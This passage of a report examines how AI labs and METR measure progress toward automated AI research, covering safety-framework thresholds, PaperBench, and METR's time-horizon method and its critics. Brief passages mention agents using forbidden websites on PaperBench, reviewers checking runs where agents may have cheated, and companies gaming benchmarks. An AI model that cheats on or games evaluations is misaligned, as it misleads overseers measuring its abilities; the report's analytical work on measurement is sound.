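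Since April 2026, the framework has let the company use direct information about its own research, in addition to tests, to decide whether a model is near either level. The company argues that outsiders may work harder than Google at getting a model to produce a weapon, for example, but that no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI R&D, so Google would notice a speed-up in its own laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes an assessment of this broader kind. The assessment found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, but found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

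### OpenAI's "High" level

OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of AI self-improvement in its April 2025 version. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

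OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes the tests behind such judgements, and RE-Bench is not among them. The company uses five others:

- finding bugs in its own past research experiments
- writing fast code for its own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
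- improving an existing model, in a shortened version of PostTrainBench
- entering 72 Kaggle-style competitions, in a revised MLE-bench with newer problems in place of those that had become too easy.

OpenAI introduced this set with GPT-5.6 Sol because one of its older tests was close to saturation and another contained problems that no model could solve under test conditions.

The debugging test uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. That was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High, so the threshold must be above 78%. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments, and because fixing them takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. It expects improvement at debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability. The test is closer to a laboratory's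 daily work than most of RE-Bench, and rivals cannot take it because the bugs come from OpenAI's private experiments.

### Could a shared measure coordinate restraint?

In the convergence claim, a public benchmark is a target that rivals chase, but they could also use it to decide when to slow down. A laboratory that delays a model or pays for heavy security falls behind rivals that do neither, so it may prefer to act only if they act too. Each company would then need to know when the others had reached the same level of ability, which it could learn from a common test with a published threshold. On this view, a benchmark might narrow the gap between laboratories and still make the outcome safer, because several of them would reach the warning threshold at about the same time.

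Google DeepMind's framework gives some support to the first part of this argument. It states that certain safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and that the entire frontier field must adopt the level 4 security it recommends for automated AI R&D. A company that thinks this way has a reason to want its rivals measured on a common scale, but the framework doesn't propose RE-Bench or any other test as that scale.

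The thresholds that exist in 2026 are hard to compare:

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Less than full automation | AI progress has sped up substantially because of the model | Every researcher has the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Full automation | The model can replace any team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | The model outperforms human research scientists, or progress runs at five times the 2024 pace |
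| Public or adapted public tests | Five RE-Bench tasks | Revised MLE-bench, PostTrainBench Lite, a small training task |
| Private evidence | The company's own research progress | Internal bugs, code for its own hardware |

OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps researchers, while Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on how much that help speeds up progress. A model could give every researcher a capable assistant without speeding up progress substantially, if a shortage of computing power rather than of engineers was holding up experiments. OpenAI might then declare its model High while Google DeepMind, with an equally good model, did not declare that it had reached the acceleration level.

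Even similar tests use different scales. OpenAI's small training task rewards a faster training script, as Optimize LLM Foundry does, but its scale runs from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a training time of zero seconds. The running times in Google DeepMind's model card would give Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.84 and the human reference solution 0.69 on OpenAI's scale, compared with 1.60 and 1 on METR's. Converting the scores helps only if each company's safety threshold is known.

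The companies would also have to respond similarly once they crossed the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 policy called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework requires an assessment of safeguards before the company releases a model at either critical level or puts it to high-risk internal use, but not before further development. This difference is large for automated AI research, because a laboratory may gain more from continuing to develop such a model than from selling access to it.

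A shared measure could weaken restraint. Google DeepMind's rule lets it accept less security than it recommends if its protection already matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models of similar ability. If a public test shows that a rival's model is equally capable, and the rival guards it poorly, Google DeepMind could use the rule to justify spending less on its own security. If the rival guards its model well, the same test could support higher standards.

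RE-Bench results have not triggered restrictions on the Gemini 3 models, because both scored below the alert threshold and the company's rules therefore required no response. The restricted launches of 2026 had other explanations. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to, and it rated the models below High in self-improvement at the time. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that Gemini 4 Argon went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, which suggests more concern about hacking than about AI R&D. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and it based that decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

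In cybersecurity, a threshold did change a company's behaviour. When OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in that field, it encrypted the model's files, extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use, and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new rules. It then released the model broadly with additional safeguards. The threshold was OpenAI's own and bound no other company. In the launches described here, no score on a public AI R&D test had led Google DeepMind or OpenAI to take comparable precautions.

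## PaperBench: reproducing published AI research

PaperBench tests whether an agent can rebuild the results of a published machine-learning paper from scratch. OpenAI released it in April 2025, six months after MLE-bench. The agent gets no starting code, unlike in RE-Bench, and no score to improve as it works. The skill may matter especially to a laboratory that is behind, because quickly copying published methods would leave it fewer to work out for itself.

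### What the agent has to rebuild

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that a leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, singled out in 2024. The agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code needed to repeat the experiments. It may browse the web but not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and gave zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

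The agent also has to write a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators copy the agent's work to a clean machine with one graphics processor and run the script there. This helps them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

### A weighted tree of requirements

Each paper has a rubric, which OpenAI's engineers wrote with one of its authors over several weeks. It starts from a single requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and divides it into smaller ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. These smallest requirements, the leaves of the tree, are pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves between them, of three kinds:

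- Code development: the source code appears to do what the paper describes.
- Execution: the script ran the step successfully.
- Result match: the output agrees with the paper's finding.

Each requirement has a weight based on its importance relative to its neighbours, and a larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores of the smaller requirements under it. For example, a paper might propose a new training method (weight 2) and compare it with an older one in an experiment (weight 3).

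| Part | Leaf | Kind | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The new method is coded correctly | Code | 3 | 1 |
| Method | The older method is coded correctly | Code | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment | The code for the comparison is correct | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment | The comparison runs on every dataset | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment | The new method wins by the published margin | Result | 2 | 0 |

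The agent made a mistake in the older method, so the experiment runs but gives the wrong answer. The calculation is

method = (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75

experiment = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.50

whole paper = (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.60.

OpenAI also published a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code leaves and never runs the script. The method still scores 0.75, but the experiment now scores 1. The agent therefore scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 0.90 on the whole paper without having reproduced its finding.

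### Checking the grader

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI uses a language model as the judge. For each leaf of the rubric, the judge reads the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files, and decides whether the attempt meets that requirement.

To check the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's grades with theirs. They used the F1 score, which falls both when a judge passes bad work and when it fails good work. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per attempt, while random guessing scored 0.49. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830.

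The judge's F1 score was 0.94 on result leaves but only 0.72 on code leaves, probably because comparing two numbers is easier than spotting a mistake in code by reading it. Code-Dev depends entirely on code leaves, where the judge scored lowest.

### The first scores

The early 2025 agents wrote a fair amount of correct code but reproduced almost no results. The table shows average scores in per cent, overall and for each kind of leaf.

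| | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, prevented from stopping early | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Human experts, on three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The human experts were machine-learning researchers who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Three people attempted each paper, and the table shows the best attempt after 48 hours of work. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led at first, as the agents did on RE-Bench, but it barely improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

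This comparison is now out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, treats it as an early-2025 result and describes rapid progress on a related benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce a paper's results using its original code. No agent scored above 21% on the hardest tasks in 2024, but one running on a late-2025 model reached 78%. The benchmark's maintainers then declared it solved.

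### Three companies, two versions of the test

At least three companies have reported PaperBench scores for their own models: OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI used ten of the 20 papers, those with smaller datasets, to test for AI self-improvement. In November 2025, OpenAI reported its best result so far, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and in December it reported a score one percentage point lower for GPT-5.2. OpenAI no longer listed PaperBench among its self-improvement tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

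The two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba, reported Code-Dev scores instead and presented them as evidence of coding ability. Moonshot's scores are in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), and Alibaba's are in its Qwen team's model card for Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched on 3 August.

| Reported by | Model | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9 |
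| | GPT-5.2 | 63.7 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 63.5 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| | Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |

Moonshot measured the Claude and GPT scores itself, as it did when it could not find a published score, so Claude's inclusion in the table is not evidence that Anthropic has adopted the benchmark.

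Alibaba's table labels its row "PaperBench" and specifies only in a footnote that the scores are for Code-Dev. The Decoder then reported the 93% as a PaperBench score. The score on the full test would probably be much lower. In o1's results from 2025, the full score was roughly 0.45 times the Code-Dev score plus five points, so 93% on Code-Dev would correspond to 47% on the full test. But the relationship was weak even for o1, and newer agents may be much better at running the code they write.

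On these figures, the best Chinese model went from nine points behind the best American model to 2.5 points ahead in six months. This is only tentative evidence of catching up, because Moonshot and Alibaba ran separate tests on different models, and Alibaba used Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge. Scores near the top of the scale also leave little room for a large lead.

The models rank differently on *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer test published in October with 93 reproduction tasks from several sciences. GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average score, 59.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 55.1%. Qwen3.8-Max came last of the seven models listed, with 46.8%. It trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by about five points on modelling and about ten on execution, which Code-Dev leaves out. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks reach well beyond machine learning, and because the GPT models ran in OpenAI's scaffold while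 Qwen ran in Anthropic's. But the results give little support to the idea that Alibaba has caught up at reproducing research.

There is also little sign that PaperBench redirected Alibaba's work. From Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max, the Code-Dev score rose by 28 points, while scores on the software engineering tests DeepSWE and FrontierSWE rose by 35 and 33. The PaperBench score seems to have risen along with general coding ability. Models could have been trained on the test, since its rubrics are public and the original code for almost all the papers is online. Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have memorised some of that code, which would raise the scores of American and Chinese models alike.

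### Could copying help a follower catch up?

A rival laboratory can seldom use a published paper immediately. Starace and colleagues found that authors' own code is often incomplete or faulty, and they estimate that an expert needs at least several days to replicate one of PaperBench's papers. A laboratory whose agents could replicate papers overnight could try many more published methods and keep the ones that worked.

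Laboratories that are behind might gain more than the leaders from agents that can replicate published research, because they have more to learn from the leaders' papers than the leaders have from theirs. This is an inference. Starace and colleagues argue that agents able to replicate and then improve on frontier research could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to manage it, but they don't discuss which laboratories would benefit most.

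The inference could also be wrong. Leaders can read the same papers, and they have better agents and more computing power to test what they find. A leader that kept its own methods secret while using its agents to adopt everyone else's would increase its lead.

In its report, Moonshot tested a method credited to DeepSeek for managing an agent's limited working memory, and Kimi K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 60.6% to 74.9%. A useful method therefore spread from one laboratory to another through publication, as happened more visibly in the NanoGPT speedrun, but Moonshot doesn't suggest that an agent did the copying.

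The report also describes Toggle, Moonshot's own training method for shortening a model's reasoning. Training alternates between a phase in which the model can use as many words as it needs and one in which length can affect its reward. In the second phase, once the model solves a problem often enough, it earns a reward only for correct answers within a length limit, which Moonshot sets from the lengths of earlier correct answers. Toggle cut output length by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance.

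A rival's agent could write code for Toggle from the formulas in the report, but it could not recreate the "proprietary in-house expert models" that helped produce Kimi's training examples, or the roughly 15 trillion tokens of text and images used in one stage of training. Alibaba likewise released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max without fully disclosing its training data and methods, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

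PaperBench also leaves out much of the research that a trailing laboratory would most like to copy. Its makers excluded papers that required training across several machines or relied on closed models such as GPT-4. They also excluded papers if at least three-quarters of the authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, including affiliations with some commercial laboratories. A high score shows that an agent can rebuild academic work on a single machine, but it doesn't show that the agent could reproduce a rival's frontier training run.

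Alibaba seems interested in replication itself. Tabbit's summary of the Qwen3.8-Max launch post mentions a demonstration in which the model worked for about 125 hours to reproduce a paper, writing 7,600 lines of code and carrying out 33 rounds of training. Companies choose their own demonstrations, so this one is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

Even reliable copying would cover only part of automated AI research. A published paper supplies the question, the method and evidence that the method works. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received only a question, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The contrast is milder for Qwen3.8-Max, which leads Alibaba's comparison on PaperBench but trails all three American models on MLS-Bench-Lite, a test of how well agents improve machine-learning methods. A laboratory whose agents are good only at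 copying could come close to the leader's published work and still depend on others for new ideas.

### Cost and uptake

In 2025, running an o1 agent for 12 hours on one paper cost about $400, so all 20 papers cost $8,000, and grading them added $1,320. Scores varied so much between runs that Starace and colleagues recommended repeating the test, and three runs would have cost about $28,000. They expected a single Code-Dev run to cost $4,200, including grading, and to need no graphics processor.

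These costs matter to academics. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) calls the full test expensive and slow, so it uses a reduced set of Code-Dev papers and limits each run to one hour. Setting up the test also takes work. The UK AI Security Institute's version, Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, is labelled "work in progress".

A frontier company can afford $28,000, and some have reportedly spent far more on a single puzzle benchmark. Cost probably isn't the only reason OpenAI stopped listing PaperBench, since it kept MLE-bench, which is also expensive to run. But even a rich company has a reason to choose a shorter version of a test that takes days and needs special equipment. OpenAI chose ten papers, and Moonshot and Alibaba chose Code-Dev, so OpenAI's published results can't be compared with theirs.

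An expensive test can therefore be a weaker shared target even if its price deters nobody. The cheap version of PaperBench spread further among rivals, but it measures less and is already close to saturation. Replacing it would be slow because every rubric takes weeks of work with a paper's author, and only 20 of the 42 authors OpenAI approached agreed to help. Laboratories also have plenty of alternatives, and *NatureBench* (2026) lists eight other benchmarks that turn published papers into tasks for agents.

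## METR's time horizon: how it is computed and what it has shown

MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench each have their own scale, so their scores cannot be compared with one another. METR's time horizon puts many different tasks on one scale, human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Tasks can always be longer, so the scale has no maximum. METR can use it to compare models from 2019 with models from 2026 and to calculate how fast models are improving.

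### How METR calculates it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most came from three sets: 97 software tasks from a collection called HCAST, the seven RE-Bench tasks, and 66 tasks that take a person less than a minute, which are short enough for early models. Five examples show the range:

| Human time | Task |
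|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data to another format, and write the program |
| 8 hours | Write GPU code that makes a tool for testing trades about 30 times faster |

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks, asking them to finish each one as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

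Agents then attempt each of the same tasks several times, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, a run succeeds if it matches the average score that people reached in about eight hours. Human reviewers look at runs in which the agent may have cheated.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

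Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for it: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts success four times out of five. These two points are enough to recover the curve:

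β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / (ln 137 − ln 25) ≈ 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

For a one-hour task, β × (ln 137 − ln 60) is about 0.67, which gives a 66% chance of success. Other lengths work the same way:

| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate. The 80% figure is less reliable because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, its curve may become flatter, and its 80% horizon can then fall without the model getting worse at anything.

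### What an hour on the scale means

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people. It is not the time an agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. A company could rely on the agent for some of these tasks if it knew which ones.

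The people METR times are new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. People who know a project work much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of changes to METR's own software. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

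Time horizons also vary widely by type of task. In METR's follow-up work, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

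Agents soon began to outgrow the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks that determined the horizon took people eight hours or less, so METR issued a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR removed some flawed tasks, and the new suite has 228. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated pace of recent progress rose with the revision. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put it at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

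The new suite was adequate for only a few months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). By early March, when Cotra had joined METR, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

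On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

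| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The rows come from different versions of the suite, so they show the general rise better than the exact increase from one model to the next.

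A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year. Tenfold annual growth requires doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in just under fourteen months, in the spring of 2027. That pace may not last until then. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of companies' computing and can no longer expand so quickly.

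### Weaker results on work that needs judgment

METR can calculate a time horizon only for tasks with a clear test of success. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so the horizon may rise fastest on the tasks that are easiest to train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found signs of this across other benchmarks. The measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

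For the November report, METR therefore also gave models open-ended tasks related to AI R&D. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is a realistic sample of AI research, because a laboratory needs good tests to find out whether a change to its models has worked. A designer has to decide what is worth measuring and notice how a test could mislead. These are close to the skills that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. In June, METR saw Mythos 5 have similar trouble choosing which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

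Models are improving at this work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is odd that models could reach the bar without producing anything useful, unless the bar is set below usefulness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR can say that models' judgment is improving, but it has no doubling time for that improvement.

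### Too few long tasks

The intervals for recent models are wide partly because there are too few difficult tasks. Cotra's essay, reposted as *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, counts 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate would fall to 50%.

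With so few tasks, the estimates also depend more on the method of analysis. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Earlier models' horizons changed less.

Adding long tasks is expensive because people have to be timed doing them. Having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

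In a January 2026 reply to critics for METR, Thomas Kwa acknowledged that the time horizon estimates are imprecise, writing that he did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He argued that the long-run trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon, because an error of a factor of two is small compared with the growth in horizons from seconds to hours.

This defence works for the speed of progress but not for the gap between two laboratories. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with twice its rival's horizon is about 3.6 months ahead. METR's error bars have historically covered about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's result. Even so, the chart can't reliably show whether a follower has gone from three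 months behind to two.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. The curves matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argued that the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. Kwa had already described the 80% horizons as something of an afterthought, and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

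### Uncertain human times

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people exclude failed attempts. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. If slower workers are more likely to give up, using only successful attempts makes a task look shorter than it is. Kwa replied that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and that counting the failures would have increased the estimated task times. Every model's horizon would then have been longer.

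For some tasks, METR has no reliable measure of how long humans take and uses an expert's estimate. This is more common among the long tasks, which matter most for recent models. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised the concern that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of these tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

A re-analysis published on 29 November 2026 measured how much these problems matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and estimated times, and carried the uncertainty through to the results:

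| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Assume a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | The doubling time changes by less than 10% |

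The doubling time barely moves because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would change the slope because METR would have underestimated how long those tasks are relative to the easy ones.

### Unrealistic tasks and training towards the test

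Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), criticised the tasks as unrealistic. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that a computer can't score. To see whether this distorts the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This supports the trend within METR's suite but is weaker evidence about real research, because even the messier tasks had to be scorable automatically.

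METR also points to benchmarks in other subjects, where horizons have grown similarly. Witkin replied in Transformer that these benchmarks share METR's weaknesses: many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are just as artificial, and the leading companies train their models hard for all of them.

The LessWrong user shash42 made a related objection in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). METR has published the topics of its tasks, so a company could train on similar problems and lengthen its models' horizons without making them better in general. METR keeps some tasks private, which stops companies from training on the exact problems but not on the same kinds of problem. Kwa partly conceded the point, since anything a computer can grade can become a training environment. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories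 have, which he called hard. A rise in the horizon could therefore come from general progress, training on similar tasks or both.

### The October 2026 re-analysis

Human time is useful as a scale only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Experts supplied the human times for 29% of the tasks.

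The two statisticians adapted item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is from who gets it right. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the systems' successes and failures on it, how long it takes humans, and the results on similar tasks. They then compared difficulty with human time. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

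This was close to true for most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which allows for the flat stretch, predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models of the GPT-4 era. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the latest figures.

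The re-analysis also supports METR's chart in one respect. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each system's overall ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's line therefore tracks general ability on these tasks well, even where converting that ability into human time is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They assumed that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate, so their re-analysis can't answer objections on those points.

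If difficulty also rises slowly across some range of longer tasks, say from 30 to 100 hours, horizons could jump from one end of that range to the other with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the chart would seem to stall while models kept improving.

### How well the horizon tracks automated AI research

Results from inside OpenAI suggest that agents can handle much less in daily research than their horizons imply. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks estimated at four to eight hours, up from 13%. The task length at which these agents succeed half the time is therefore around two to three hours, well below the roughly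 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier.

The difference between contractors and maintainers might explain much of this gap. If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long here too, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take someone familiar with the code between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. That range overlaps only the lower part of OpenAI's two to three hours. The explanation works only if OpenAI's estimates are for people who already know the project, and the ratio comes from a small sample of METR's own code.

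The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, implying about 12 minutes for the latter. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks, not measured by METR. But an agent that fails a fifth of the time on 12-minute tasks needs frequent checking.

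Success also depends on the kind of work, not just its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is engineering, not a choice of research direction, so judgment alone doesn't explain the weaker results in practice.

A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research either. Kwa points out that an agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. To estimate the speed-up, METR would need to know how long researchers spend instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their work. This evidence comes from inside companies, where METR has begun to look for it, including in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October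 2026* (2026).

A long horizon is probably necessary for automated AI research, because research projects last for weeks and contain a great deal of engineering. METR's chart is good evidence that agents are quickly becoming able to do longer pieces of well-defined work, but poor evidence of how close they are to automating research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. METR's chart is based on checkable tasks, so it would not show how quickly agents were learning to do that part of the work. If they learn it slowly, their horizons could reach months while people continue to direct the research.

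## Whether METR's chart pushes companies towards automated AI research

METR's chart plots an ability that AI agents would need before they could take over a laboratory's research, and anyone can extend its trend line into the future. Companies might treat the line as a schedule, and investors might fund them to keep to it. People around METR were debating this kind of risk well before the chart appeared in March 2025.

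### Christiano's case for publishing

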